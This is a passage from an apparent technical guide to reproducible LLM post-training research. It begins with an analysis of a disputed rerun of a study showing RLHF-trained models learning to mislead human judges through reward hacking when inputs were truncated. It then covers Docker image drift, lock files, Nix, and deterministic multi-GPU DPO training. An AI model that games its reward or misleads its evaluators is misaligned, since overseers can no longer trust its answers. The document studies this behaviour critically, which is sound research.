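| Rerun of the released code, Llama 2 | Cut and hidden as above | Rose | Fell slightly |
| New model and prompts | Cut and hidden as above | Rose | Stayed near chance |
| New model and prompts | Full text for both | Rose | 49% to 72% |

The size of the reward can't be compared between set-ups because each reward model has its own scale.

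### How much the cuts explain

The last two rows differ only in access to the story, and their final accuracy differs by about 20 points. This is strong evidence that the missing text kept the policy from learning to answer correctly. The policy had been given only a shortened copy of the story, and the reward model had been given none. Because the team fixed both problems together, the comparison doesn't show which one lowered accuracy more.

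The summary of the rerun goes further, attributing the reward hacking in the original training runs "entirely" to the cut stories and the uninformed reward model. Reward hacking means raising the training reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. Chandna and colleagues count it as present when the reward rises and accuracy falls. By that definition, their third row contradicts their summary, because reward hacking did not return when they put both flaws back. The new base model, the prompts or the tuning must also have mattered. The quotation checker may also help explain why reward hacking did not return. If it was still running, it could have flagged false quotations to the reward model even without the story.

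The team didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately. They argue that the original result looks fragile either way, because it depends on either an older model or prompts that a small improvement would change. That is reasonable, but it is different from saying that the cuts explain everything.

Wen and colleagues define reward hacking as a significant rise in the training reward without a matching improvement in correctness, so accuracy doesn't have to fall. The third row fits that definition. On this reading, reward hacking occurs with the cut stories and goes away with the full ones, so the summary is much closer to the evidence. The two readings differ over a drop of about two percentage points, which would be five answers out of 250, and the rerun gives no spread over seeds, so I would put little weight on whether accuracy fell slightly or stayed flat.

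The rerun also had no human judges, so it didn't test the original study's most striking finding. A policy with 72% accuracy could still argue more convincingly than before for the answers it gets wrong. Chandna and colleagues reply that a policy has to hack the reward model before it can mislead people this way, which is also the mechanism Wen and colleagues propose. The effect on people is therefore probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

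The team also did not retrain with the other two rewards. The task-specific reward model probably has a worse version of the same problem, because it never saw the stories during its own training either. The programming experiment is less clear. Its code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which removed the end of roughly 30% of them (35% according to the rerun's summary). It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs that judges found hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of the effect. The rerun therefore weakens the programming result less than the rest of the original paper, although the reward in that experiment came from automatic tests, not learned preferences.

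### The original team's reply

Chandna and colleagues contacted the original authors before publishing, but the two groups could not agree on how to interpret the results. Their 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, included a section for the original authors' reply. The later ICLR version leaves out that section.

The original authors say that they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that a reward that a model can exploit doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional. They call the experiment a model organism, meaning that researchers give a model a known weakness to study its effects. The flaws in the reward models were part of that design.

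They also defend the set-up as realistic. Truncation is common in popular reinforcement-learning libraries, including TRLX, which they used. They say the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others can't. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article.

The point about intention is a good one, because every learned reward model has flaws, and if any exploitable flaw made an experiment artificial, nobody could study unintended reward hacking. The comparison with hurried people is less convincing, because the judges had the passage and could look for a quotation in it, while the reward model couldn't check anything. The judges were still short of time, since at 250 words a minute they could read about 750 words in three minutes, or roughly a fifth of an average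 passage.

The human judgements used to train the task-specific reward model also came from an earlier study by Khan and colleagues, which set no time limit. Wen told the critics that the judges in that study couldn't see the whole story either. But those judges had a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, arguments for both sides, neither of which the reward model had.

Truncation is common, and it may have little effect on training when it only shortens an occasional long prompt. But this program removed about nine tenths of the average passage, usually including the evidence for the answer.

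Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the paper never mentions these choices. A table in the appendix lists the inputs for each stage and leaves the story out of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy the first 482 tokens, so a reader would reasonably assume that the table was abbreviated.

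The critics accept that optimising for human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. I think the reading results are best understood as evidence about RLHF when the policy lacks the facts and the reward model can't check them. Some real training runs may meet those conditions, but the paper's claim about standard RLHF is broader.

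### Checking what the model saw

A result can be repeatable without being valid. With its original settings, the released code cuts the stories at the same place on every run, regardless of the seed, and the repeated letter persisted across several runs.

Reading the settings might not reveal the problem either. The programming configuration sets a total length of 768 tokens and a response length of 384, and the code subtracts the second from the first to get the prompt limit. A reader can't tell from those numbers that about a third of the problems lose their endings, because that depends on how long the dataset's problems are. Researchers therefore also need to publish the effective setting, meaning the text each model received after truncation (a later section covers the rest of a run manifest).

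This is easy to check. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues added a marker to the end of every problem description, applied the 384-token limit and counted how often the marker survived. Researchers can also convert a few training inputs from tokens back to text, for both the policy and the reward model, and read them. Counting the SFT model's answers would have revealed the preference for B before any PPO run.

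The missing SFT code made such checks harder. Chandna and colleagues had to write their own version from general descriptions provided by the original authors. Wen's released question-answering model, *MisleadLM-QA*, didn't supply the missing details because its Hugging Face page had no model card, where developers usually describe a model's training data and intended inputs.

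## Rebuilding container images from their build files

Chandna and colleagues could rerun the study of misleading models because most of its code was public. Code also needs its libraries, which researchers often specify in a Dockerfile, assuming that anyone can rebuild the original container image from it. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) reviews 60 papers, books and web pages and finds that some treat the Dockerfile and the image as interchangeable. For example, a workflow for psychologists describes sharing either one as a guarantee of a replicable environment.

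Malka and colleagues then tested the assumption by rebuilding 5,298 images from 2023. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) reports a similar test on 2,000 software projects. Both studies cover ordinary software, not machine learning, but they are useful here because a training image goes through the same build process.

### What Docker fetches during a build

A simple Dockerfile might have four instructions, which start from the base image `python:3.13-slim`, copy in a list of packages called `requirements.txt`, install those packages and copy in the program. Docker runs the instructions in order and stores the files that each one adds or changes as a layer. The finished image is a stack of layers with a little configuration. Each layer has its own hash, and the image's digest depends on all of them, so changing a single byte changes the digest.

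Much of an image's content comes from outside its Dockerfile. The first line refers to the base image by a tag, and Docker's *Building best practices* warns that the tag may now point to a different image. Some publishers move their tags deliberately. RAPIDS (2025), a project that publishes GPU libraries for data science, replaced separate tags for each minor version of CUDA with one rolling tag per major version. An image that used to be labelled `cuda12.9` is now labelled `cuda12`, and that label moves to a newer image when a newer CUDA 12 comes out.

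The packages can change too. If `requirements.txt` lists `transformers` without a version number, the build installs the newest compatible version available that day. Adding a version number fixes the version of that package but not the versions of its dependencies, which may have loose requirements of their own.

A base image can also disappear. NVIDIA's *Cuda Image Support Policy* sets an end-of-life date for each set of CUDA images, tied to the GPU driver released with it. NVIDIA deletes the tags six months after that date. For CUDA 11.7.1, the end-of-life date was May 2023.

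Docker's cache can hide these problems from the person who wrote the build file. Docker reuses a layer from the previous build when the instruction and its inputs haven't changed. At the first instruction where either has changed, it reruns that instruction and all the ones below it. A researcher may therefore work for a year with packages installed on the first day, while a colleague who builds the same file on a new machine gets the current versions.

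### Images from 2023, rebuilt two years later

Malka and colleagues took builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023 from the logs of GitHub's automated build service, which gave the exact commit and settings. In earlier studies, it was often unclear whether a Dockerfile that failed had ever worked. The team rebuilt each image in a fresh virtual machine less than two years after the original build, and 3,836 images (72%) still built.

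For 1,096 of these, the team also had the original image and could list the packages in both:

| What the rebuilt image had in common with the original | Images, out of 1,096 |
|---|---|
| The same packages, in any version | 573 |
| The same packages and major versions | 406 |
| The same packages, major and minor versions | 271 |
| The same packages in exactly the same versions | 70 |

(An earlier version of the paper, *Docker does not Guarantee Reproducibility*, reports 57 exact matches among 993 pairs.) Only four rebuilt images had identical contents in every file.

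Most of the changes were small. In the median image, 22.6% of the packages had a different version, but less than 3% differed in the major or minor version number. These differences are probably acceptable for repeating an experiment with new seeds, but they are not acceptable when the weights must be identical.

The original images were not safe either. The logs showed where 3,620 of them had gone, and 2,079 of those were no longer available.

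Only 43 of the 1,462 failed builds failed because their base image was no longer available. Malka and colleagues did not sort the rest by cause. The earlier papers they reviewed mostly attribute such failures to changes in what a Dockerfile downloads, such as a new release of one library that no longer works with another.

The usual remedy is to pin versions, and the team tested how much this and related advice helped. It used Hadolint, a program that checks Dockerfiles for bad habits, and added two checks of its own. In a regression, broken rules explained about 5% of the variation in whether an image still built and 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact version. Some pinning rules were associated with slightly worse results, though the effects were below 3%. Dockerfiles for Docker's official images, which experts maintain, did better, and 106 of 121 (88%) still built.

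The regression tested the usual pinning advice, which leaves a lot unpinned. Hadolint accepts `ubuntu:22.04` as a pinned base image, although that tag points to a new image whenever Ubuntu publishes an update. It also accepts an install command that reads `requirements.txt`, whatever that file contains. The regression therefore doesn't show that pinning is ineffective, and it provides little evidence about Dockerfiles that use digests and complete lists of packages.

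### Two builds in a row

Solarin studied the narrower question of whether two clean builds on the same machine give the same image. The study sampled 2,000 projects from 19,262 GitHub projects that had at least five stars and had changed a Dockerfile in 2024. Of the sampled projects, 1,123 (56%) produced an image. The rest include projects that Solarin couldn't download and builds that timed out, and some of those Dockerfiles may never have worked.

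Only 30 of the 1,123 (2.7%) gave the same digest twice. Solarin then fixed the timestamps with the `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` setting and an option that rewrites file times, and another 209 matched. The other 79% still differed.

All of Solarin's comparison reports list differences in timestamps or other file metadata, and 78% list differences in file order. System logs differed in 43% of the reports, caches in 37% and compiled files in 20%. For example, Python puts a timestamp in the compiled copies of its source files by default.

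Hardly any of this would affect a training run, since a different date in a log doesn't change a gradient. Solarin also rebuilt the official image for the Go programming language. Two of its five layers differed, by nine bytes and two bytes, and the layer with Go itself was identical. Even differences this small change a digest. If two digests match, the images are the same, but if they differ, somebody has to unpack both images to find out whether the difference is a log entry or a new version of PyTorch.

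The problems found in the two studies also need different repairs. Solarin's template for a reproducible Dockerfile deletes logs and caches, which helps two builds made on the same day match. But the template starts from the tag `python:3.12-slim` and installs system packages without version numbers, so it could pass Solarin's test today and produce different software next year.

### Images for machine learning and research

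Training images seem to be no easier to rebuild. In *ML in a Box*, Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) tried to build 1,803 Dockerfiles from machine-learning projects, and 41% succeeded. This rate isn't comparable with the 72% of Malka and colleagues, because nobody knew whether the 1,803 files had ever built. The images for training had a median size of 17.25 GB, and the largest was 125 GB.

In *Longitudinal Study of Software Environments Produced by Dockerfiles from Research Artifacts*, Guilloteau, Waehren and Ciorba (2025) rebuilt five Dockerfiles that accompanied papers at a computing conference every month from October 2024 to July 2025. By the end, between 12% and 28% of the packages had changed in the three environments they plotted. Some of the largest jumps came when Ubuntu updated the image behind the tag `ubuntu:22.04`. Of 29 packages installed with pip, Python's package installer,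 only 13 still had their original version. Five Dockerfiles are too few to estimate a general rate, but something changed almost every month, and papers often spend longer than that in review.

### A Dockerfile for a DPO run

The following file is typical of what a group might write for a DPO experiment with PyTorch, TRL and DeepSpeed. The base image is a real one from NVIDIA's *CUDA Deep Learning* series and includes CUDA, cuDNN and NCCL, the library that GPUs use to exchange gradients. (The `FROM` lines omit the address of NVIDIA's registry.)

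```dockerfile
FROM nvidia/cuda-dl-base:26.06-cuda13.3-devel-ubuntu24.04
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y python3-dev python3-venv
RUN python3 -m venv /opt/venv
ENV PATH=/opt/venv/bin:$PATH
RUN pip install torch transformers trl deepspeed wheel
RUN pip install flash-attn --no-build-isolation
COPY . /app
CMD ["python", "/app/train_dpo.py"]
```

The package `flash-attn`, which contains fast GPU kernels for attention, is the most fragile part of the build. Its installer looks for a prebuilt file that matches the installed versions of PyTorch, CUDA and Python, and compiles the kernels if there isn't one. The result therefore depends on whichever version of PyTorch the line above fetched. If that PyTorch was built for a different major version of CUDA than the one in the base image, the compilation fails.

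A pinned version looks like this:

```dockerfile
FROM nvidia/cuda-dl-base@sha256:<digest of the base image>
COPY snapshot.sources /etc/apt/sources.list.d/ubuntu.sources
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y python3-dev python3-venv
RUN python3 -m venv /opt/venv
ENV PATH=/opt/venv/bin:$PATH
COPY requirements.lock wheels/ /build/
RUN pip install --only-binary :all: --require-hashes \
    --find-links /build -r /build/requirements.lock
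COPY train_dpo.py config.yaml /app/
CMD ["python", "/app/train_dpo.py", "--config", "/app/config.yaml"]
```

| Part of the build | What can go wrong in the first file | What the second file does |
|---|---|---|
| Base image | NVIDIA can move the tag or delete it | Accepts only the image with this digest |
| Ubuntu packages | The build installs whatever is newest | Takes packages from a dated snapshot of Ubuntu's archive |
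| Python packages | Direct and indirect dependencies both drift | Installs the exact files in the lock file and rejects any others |
| Attention kernels | The installer may download or compile them, against an unknown PyTorch | Installs a copy that the group compiled once and stored |
| Experiment code | The whole folder goes in, including forgotten edits and old checkpoints | Copies two named files |

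A lock file is a complete list of packages, including the indirect ones, with an exact version and file hash for each. Tools such as uv and pip-tools generate it from a short list of the packages the researcher wants. The hash matters because one version of a package can exist as several files.

If a package is available only as source code, a lock file can pin the source but not the binary compiled from it. The option `--only-binary` avoids this problem by refusing source packages. The group therefore has to compile `flash-attn` and DeepSpeed beforehand, put the results in the `wheels` folder and add their hashes to the lock file.

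Pinning the base image by digest doesn't prevent its deletion. If NVIDIA removes the image, the build from the second file fails at the first line. That is better than silently building with another CUDA version, but it still leaves the group without an environment.

### Keep the image and the recipe

A research group should therefore save the image it used rather than rely on rebuilding it. It can push a copy to a registry it controls and export another to a long-term archive. *mlr3torch* (2026), which presents a deep-learning package for R, provides its CPU and GPU images on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. An exported image includes the layers of its base image, so it still works after NVIDIA has deleted the original tag. A group should check the licence before publishing such an image, because NVIDIA attaches its own terms to the CUDA images.

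The main drawback of keeping images is the storage they need. Each is about 17 GB, so saving one for every small change to the code would soon fill a disk, although registries store identical layers only once. Keeping one image for the environment and recording the Git commit of the code that ran in it takes less space.

The recipe is still necessary, because a saved image is hard to change in a controlled way. *evolving frozen reproducible environments*, an online guide hosted by the University of Grenoble, gives the example of testing whether a different version of one component changes a result. The test is only informative if everything else stays the same. With a lock file, the researcher can change one version and check the file to see whether anything else changed. With only an image, the researcher has to upgrade a package by hand and hope that the installer doesn't change the others.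 Saving the downloaded packages with the recipe also removes its dependence on a public package index.

### What the image can't hold

Even a perfectly preserved image doesn't guarantee the same results. The *mlr3torch* team got exactly the same results in repeated runs of its CPU image on one machine, but warns that the same image can give different training results on another machine. PyTorch's guidance, as Hatta summarises it, gives a similar warning and extends it to different PyTorch versions.

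*EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for generating text that others can verify, illustrates the hardware limit. It reports tests of containers identified by digest, with fixed pairs of CUDA and driver versions. Outputs always matched across machines with the same GPU model, but never between an A100 and an H100. The developers were testing their own product, using kernels written to add numbers in a fixed order, and they tested only text generation, which is easier to repeat than training. They also traced some unexplained differences to faulty memory and turned on the GPUs' error correction to address it.

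For a preference-learning run, these things stay outside the image:

- The GPU driver. NVIDIA's container toolkit makes the host's driver libraries available inside the container at start-up.
- The GPU model. Donaghy and colleagues point out that the same operation can compile to different instructions on different hardware, each rounding slightly differently.
- The number of GPUs and the network between them. These affect how NCCL adds up gradients (the next section covers this and the settings that make GPU arithmetic repeatable).
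- Kernels compiled during the run. DeepSpeed and Triton, a compiler that PyTorch uses, build some kernels when a program first needs them and usually store them in the user's home directory.
- Data and model weights. Groups often keep these out of the image to save space, and Jebari and colleagues found several projects that had moved them out for this reason. A run that loads a model from Hugging Face by name gets the newest revision unless the code specifies a commit.
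- Remote judge models. The GPT-3.5 judge of Huang and colleagues ran on OpenAI's servers. An image can store the program that sends the questions, but the company can change or withdraw the model that answers them.

Data and weights are easy to pin with checksums, but a remote judge model is much harder to pin. The best a group can do is request a dated version of the model, where the company offers one, and save every judgement. Others can then check the analysis even if they can't repeat the judging.

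### The same image on every node

A large run uses several machines, or nodes, that all need the same image. Researchers can rarely use Docker on shared clusters, because its background service normally runs with administrator rights. On clusters that schedule jobs with Slurm, they mostly use Apptainer or Enroot, which run containers with the user's rights.

Apptainer converts a Docker image into a single file. The simplest way to run the same image on every node is to convert it once, put the file on shared storage and start every process from that file. The file's hash differs from the digest of the original image, so both are worth recording. Enroot can also store an image as one file, and the Pyxis plug-in lets users specify the image for a Slurm job. Specifying a path to a stored file gives every node the same contents, whereas the result of specifying a tag depends on where the tag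 points when the job starts.

Apptainer normally makes the user's home directory visible inside the container and passes on the user's environment variables. If the image uses the system's Python, a package installed in the home directory can replace the one in the image without warning. The virtual environment in the worked example keeps those packages out. Apptainer's `--cleanenv` option blocks most of the host's environment variables, including a search path that could also replace the image's packages with others.

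On Kubernetes, the other common way to run a cluster, nodes in the same training run can use different images. For most tags, a node downloads an image only if it doesn't already have one with that tag. If a group rebuilds its image under the tag `dpo-v2`, a node that ran last week's job uses the old copy, while a new node downloads the new one. Specifying the image by digest instead of tag prevents this.

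Many reinforcement-learning programs also use Ray, a Python system that starts workers on different nodes and passes data between them. Ray usually runs on top of Slurm or Kubernetes, which supplies its containers. On Kubernetes, the head node and each group of workers have separate image settings, so the digest has to be included in each one. Ray can also install extra Python packages when a job begins, which brings back the drift that the image was supposed to prevent. A simple safeguard is to have every worker report its library and driver versions at the start, and to stop the program if they differ.

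Drivers limit which images a cluster can run. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes a university cluster whose driver supports CUDA up to version 13.0. The staff offer images with CUDA 12.1, 12.4 and 13.0, and keep old tags available when they publish new ones. Under their rule, the image in the worked example, which has CUDA 13.3, would have to wait for a driver update. The older images would then run on a different driver, even though they hadn't changed.

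### Ready-made images for post-training

Reinforcement learning needs a sampling engine and a training engine that work with the same version of PyTorch, and finding such a combination can take days. The main open frameworks therefore come with their own environments.

The developers of verl, a reinforcement-learning library that began at ByteDance, publish separate Docker Hub images for vLLM and SGLang. Many of their tags from 2025 include the version numbers of the main components, which helps readers, but the developers can still reassign such a tag to a different image.

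NVIDIA publishes images for releases of NeMo RL and keeps a Dockerfile and a uv lock file with the code. NeMo RL gives different kinds of workers separate Python environments, so vLLM and Megatron can use different versions of the same dependency. A list of packages from the main environment therefore doesn't cover everything used in a run. The Allen Institute for AI includes a Dockerfile and a uv lock file with open-instruct, the code behind its Tülu models. The job scripts in open-instruct are largely written for the institute's cluster service, so outsiders may have to build the image themselves.

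These images make a good base for an experiment, and two groups that use the same one avoid many accidental differences. But most groups then add a patch or upgrade a library, so the image worth saving is the modified one that ran the experiment.

### Nix and Guix

Nix and Guix are package managers in which each package has a recipe that lists all its inputs, including the compiler, and the build can't access anything else on the machine. A single commit of the package collection therefore fixes the version of every package in it.

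The team that found so much drift in Docker images got very different results with Nix. In *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) rebuilt packages from 29 snapshots of the Nix collection between 2015 and 2024, running about 1.3 million builds. Nearly everything still built, apart from a bad period in 2015. In an earlier test, the team had rebuilt about 14,000 packages from a six-year-old snapshot, and 99.94% succeeded. The share of bitwise matches rose from 35% in the early years to 93% in 2024. The low early figure shows that Nix doesn't produce identical files automatically, and developers also had to remove build dates and similar details from the packages.

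These results are for a general collection of open-source software. A CUDA training environment is a harder case because NVIDIA distributes most of its libraries only as binaries, which Nix can download and check but not rebuild. Guix leaves proprietary software out of its main collection, so users need an additional source for CUDA. New versions of vLLM and PyTorch also tend to reach pip before Nix or Guix. A group that depends on last week's release will probably find a lock file easier, while one that wants to maintain an environment for years has more reason to learn Nix. A group that adopts Nix can keep its existing cluster set-up, because Nix can also produce ordinary container images.

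## Repeating a fine-tuning and DPO run on many GPUs with the same seed

Two training runs can use the same container image, seed and machine and still produce different weights. Chang and colleagues recorded how this happens in SFT and DPO. Their study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) compared more than 200 small models, so they needed to know how much two models differ when their training setup is the same.

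### The training runs

Most of the base models have 1 billion parameters. They come from DataDecide, a collection of pretraining runs that the Allen Institute for AI released. Chang and colleagues trained each one on a single node with eight H200 GPUs, using open-instruct and DeepSpeed, in two stages:

- SFT: two passes through a mixture of 866,138 examples, in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.00003.
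- DPO: one pass through 378,301 preference pairs, in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.0000025. This version of DPO divides the log-probability of each response by its length.

The seed sets only the order of the examples, because dropout is off and neither fine-tuning nor DPO adds a layer with random starting weights. The team also fixed the versions of the code and the data.

### Where identical runs part

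In short tests with all deterministic settings off, the team ran post-training twice with the same base model, seed and sharding setting. The losses matched for the first two steps and differed from step 3 onward.

The weights probably diverged before the loss did, because the loss is a coarse measure. The team checked this for pretraining, with three runs that started from the same weights and used the same seed. After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 weight tensors differed between runs. The differences were about 0.00025% of the size of the weights, and by step 100 they had grown to about 2%. The logged loss, which is printed to four digits, first differed somewhere between step 7 and step 26. Two of the runs shared a node and the third used another node with the same kind of GPU, but the change of node made almost no difference to the distances between the runs' weights.

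Chang and colleagues suspect the backward pass of attention, but the test didn't isolate it.

They also pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed, to step 69,369. They measured the distance between two models' weights relative to the size of the weights. Two unrelated sets of weights are about 1.41 apart on this scale, like the tips of two arrows of length 1 at right angles. Models with different seeds ended 1.42 apart. The first rerun ended 1.34 from the original, 94% of the distance between models with different seeds. Differences in hardware and software between the original and the reruns can't be the main reason, because the two reruns used the same kind of machine and still ended 1.32 apart.

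After a full pretraining run, the seed barely determined the weights. The models were equally good by the usual measure, since both reruns had a loss on held-out text within about 0.01 of the released runs' average. But the success of individual jailbreaks was only slightly more correlated across these models than across models with different seeds (a later section covers these correlations).

Post-training is much more repeatable. When the team repeated SFT and DPO from one base model with the same seed, the two results were 6.40 apart, compared with about 34 when the seed changed. These distances are meaningful only relative to each other. Every run starts from the same trained weights and takes small steps, which probably keeps the runs close together. Reusing the seed helps less for DPO alone. In a test with OLMo 2 1B, another Allen Institute model, two DPO runs with the same seed ended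 1.67 apart, while a new seed gave about 3.05, so GPU arithmetic moved the weights more than half as far as a new data order did. But the refusal rates of the two same-seed models differed by at most 1.6 percentage points on each of seven prompt sets.

### How sharding changes the order of addition

Each GPU in these runs processes two examples at a time, so eight GPUs need eight rounds, called micro-steps, for a batch of 128. Each weight receives 64 gradient contributions per update, one from each GPU at each micro-step, and DeepSpeed adds them in bf16.

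Under ZeRO-1, each GPU sums its own gradients over the eight micro-steps, and the GPUs then combine their totals once. Under ZeRO-2 and ZeRO-3, each GPU stores only a share of the gradients, so the GPUs have to combine their gradients after every micro-step and add each result to a running total.

Suppose there are only two GPUs and two micro-steps. GPU A contributes 256 and then 0, and GPU B contributes 1 and then 1.

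- ZeRO-1: GPU A's total is 256 and GPU B's is 2, which makes 258.
- ZeRO-3: the first micro-step gives 256 + 1, which bf16 rounds to 256. The second gives 1. Adding that to 256 gives 256 again.

GPUs also add their results together in a particular order. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CertiSum* that NCCL selects its method of combining numbers based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. Training libraries group the gradients of many weights into buckets before sending them, and changing the number of GPUs can change the buckets.

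In some of these methods, a gradient's position in its bucket can affect the result. In a ring, each piece of the bucket starts at a different GPU and collects the other GPUs' contributions as it travels round. The starting point sets the order of addition, so moving a gradient to another place in the bucket can change its final value.

### From ZeRO-3 to ZeRO-1

open-instruct comes with settings that use ZeRO-3 for SFT and ZeRO-2 for DPO, and Chang and colleagues trained their first models with those. ZeRO-3 saves the most memory, but each GPU has to collect the model's weights from the others for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. The GPUs spent 63% of their time communicating while no computation ran alongside.

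The team tried several faster alternatives for 50 SFT steps each. It checked whether each alternative changed the training by comparing its losses with those of two ordinary ZeRO-3 runs with the same model and seed. At every step, the alternative's loss had to stay within 1.25 times the largest gap between the two ordinary runs.

| Setting | Speed compared with ZeRO-3 | Passed the loss check? |
|---|---|---|
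| ZeRO-1 | 3.11 times | Yes |
| ZeRO-2 | 1.99 times | No |
| ZeRO-3 with tuned bucket sizes and storage | 1.40 times | Yes |
| ZeRO-3 with changed NCCL and CUDA variables | 0.99 times | Yes |

The check's limit comes from a single pair of ordinary runs, so it would be too strict if those two happened to stay close together and too loose if they drifted apart. A later experiment suggests that the limit was too strict. The team ran two training jobs at once on the same GPUs, and four of the six jobs failed the check, including two that used the original ZeRO-3 settings from which the limit was defined. Sharing a GPU might have affected the training, but one reference pair isn't enough to tell. A better check would use five or six ordinary runs, which would take little compute at 50 steps each.

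ZeRO-2 failed, with a largest gap of 1.22 against a limit of 0.81. Its loss was also higher than that of the ordinary runs at 44 of 48 steps. Rounding errors should raise the loss about as often as they lower it, so ZeRO-2 might really train differently. But a run that drifts upwards early can also stay there for a while, and the team tested ZeRO-2 only once. The team still used ZeRO-2 for DPO, as in the original recipe, without an equivalent check. Comparisons between the models are still fair because they all had the same treatment.

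The team chose ZeRO-1. In a full run, it made SFT 3.12 times faster and reduced the total compute for SFT and DPO from 66.0 to 29.8 GPU-hours. Much of the gain probably comes from combining gradients once per update instead of eight times.

Before adopting ZeRO-1 for the whole study, the team compared finished models. It required the ZeRO-1 model's distance from each of two ZeRO-3 models to be at most 1.25 times the distance between those two. The ratios were 1.16 and 1.249, so the second barely passed. The team then retrained all twelve of its earliest models with ZeRO-1, which gives much better evidence than the single test.

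| Two models after SFT and DPO | Distance between their weights |
|---|---|
| Same seed, both with ZeRO-3 (one pair) | 6.40 |
| Same seed, one with ZeRO-3 and one with ZeRO-1 (twelve pairs) | 8.97 on average |
| Different seeds, both with ZeRO-3 | 34.3 on average |
| Different seeds, both with ZeRO-1 | 34.9 on average |

Only two of the twelve pairs were within 1.25 times the original distance of 6.40, which comes from the first of three base models. The distances were larger for the other two base models. Ordinary repeat runs may also differ more for those two, but the team didn't measure this, so the switch didn't necessarily move the other ten pairs too far.

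The behaviour of the models hardly changed. On jailbreak prompts, the two models in a pair agreed with each other about as well as each agreed with itself when sampled again. Across 84 comparisons, refusal rates never differed by more than 2.23 points. The ZeRO-1 models refused less often on all seven sets of prompts, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 points on average, which is too little to matter for most studies. Even so, Chang and colleagues kept the two groups separate in their main comparisons.

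### What else changes with the number of GPUs

A different sharding setting only rearranges the sums. A different number of GPUs can change the experiment itself.

The most obvious problem is the batch size. Repeating these runs on four GPUs with the same settings gives 64 examples per update (2 × 8 × 4) instead of 128, and twice as many updates. Raising the number of micro-steps to 16 restores the batch size, but each GPU then adds up 16 contributions in bf16 instead of eight, so the rounding still differs.

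Changing the number of GPUs can also change which examples are in each batch. Some data loaders give each GPU one continuous block of the data. If there are eight examples, numbered 1 to 8, and the total batch size is four, two GPUs get the blocks 1–4 and 5–8, so the first batch contains examples 1, 2, 5 and 6. Four GPUs get two examples each, so the first batch contains 1, 3, 5 and 7. A loader that assigns examples to the GPUs in turn puts 1 to 4 in the first batch in both cases. Donaghy and colleagues use this second method in OPEN-1B, a model whose training others can verify step by step. With *R* GPUs, the piece of text numbered *m* goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of *m* divided by *R*.

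Per-process seeds make a run harder to repeat when the processes make random choices, as in the 2019 OpenAI program that gave each of its eight processes a different seed. They don't affect Chang and colleagues' runs, because only the data order is random. In PPO or GRPO, however, changing the number of GPUs usually changes which tokens are sampled, even with the same main seed.

Loss averaging is the easiest of these to miss. Suppose one GPU has a micro-batch of 10 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0.

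- Average by batch: (1.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.5
- Average by token: (10 × 1.0 + 90 × 2.0) / 100 = 1.9

In the first case, each token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much as each token in the long one. If a single GPU processed all 100 tokens together, the ordinary mean would be 1.9. Changing the grouping therefore changes how much the model learns from each token, and more precise arithmetic wouldn't remove that difference.

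Chang and colleagues used a loss that sums over tokens, so every token has the same weight. In this example the sum is 190 however the tokens are grouped. But training software usually averages gradients over GPUs and micro-steps, which divides the summed gradients by the number of micro-batches. That number was 64 in their runs and would be the same with four GPUs and 16 micro-steps. If four GPUs each processed four examples at a time, it would be 32, and the gradients would be twice as large. Adam cancels most of this difference because it divides by the typical size of the gradient. Gradient clipping would happen more often, but their runs didn't use it.

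This problem affects DPO less because its loss is an average over pairs. If every micro-batch has the same number of pairs, the average of the micro-batch averages equals the overall average. SFT and reinforcement learning need more care, because their losses often average over tokens.

### Settings that make a run repeatable

A researcher who keeps the hardware and the number of GPUs the same can remove most of the randomness with a few settings. For a PyTorch program that uses Hugging Face's Transformers library and FlashAttention's kernels, they look like this:

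```bash
export CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8
export FLASH_ATTENTION_DETERMINISTIC=1
export NCCL_ALGO=Ring
```

```python
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False
```

The first Python line switches PyTorch to deterministic versions of its operations and stops the program with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. Without the error, the researcher might not know that something random remained. The second line stops cuDNN from timing several kernels and choosing the fastest, because the fastest one can vary from run to run. Other software, including Triton, has similar automatic tuning, which needs to be turned off or set to reuse a saved choice.

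The `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` setting fixes the amount of temporary memory used by cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication. Without it, cuBLAS may use a different amount each time a program runs several streams of GPU work at once, which can change how it adds numbers. The setting takes up about 24 MB of GPU memory.

Matrix multiplication can otherwise be made repeatable with little loss of speed. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* that its results vary only if the GPU splits a single sum over several blocks of threads. Large training batches provide enough separate sums to keep the GPU busy, so splitting them is rarely necessary. Normalisation layers and the forward pass of attention usually keep each sum within one block too.

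The backward pass is the slow part of attention. Attention links each token (the query) to the earlier tokens it draws on (the keys). FlashAttention gives each block of threads a group of keys. A block can sum the gradients for its own keys alone, but the gradient for a query needs contributions from many blocks. In the fast mode, each block adds its contribution as soon as it finishes. In the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, the blocks add their contributions in a fixed order, so a block that finishes early has to wait.

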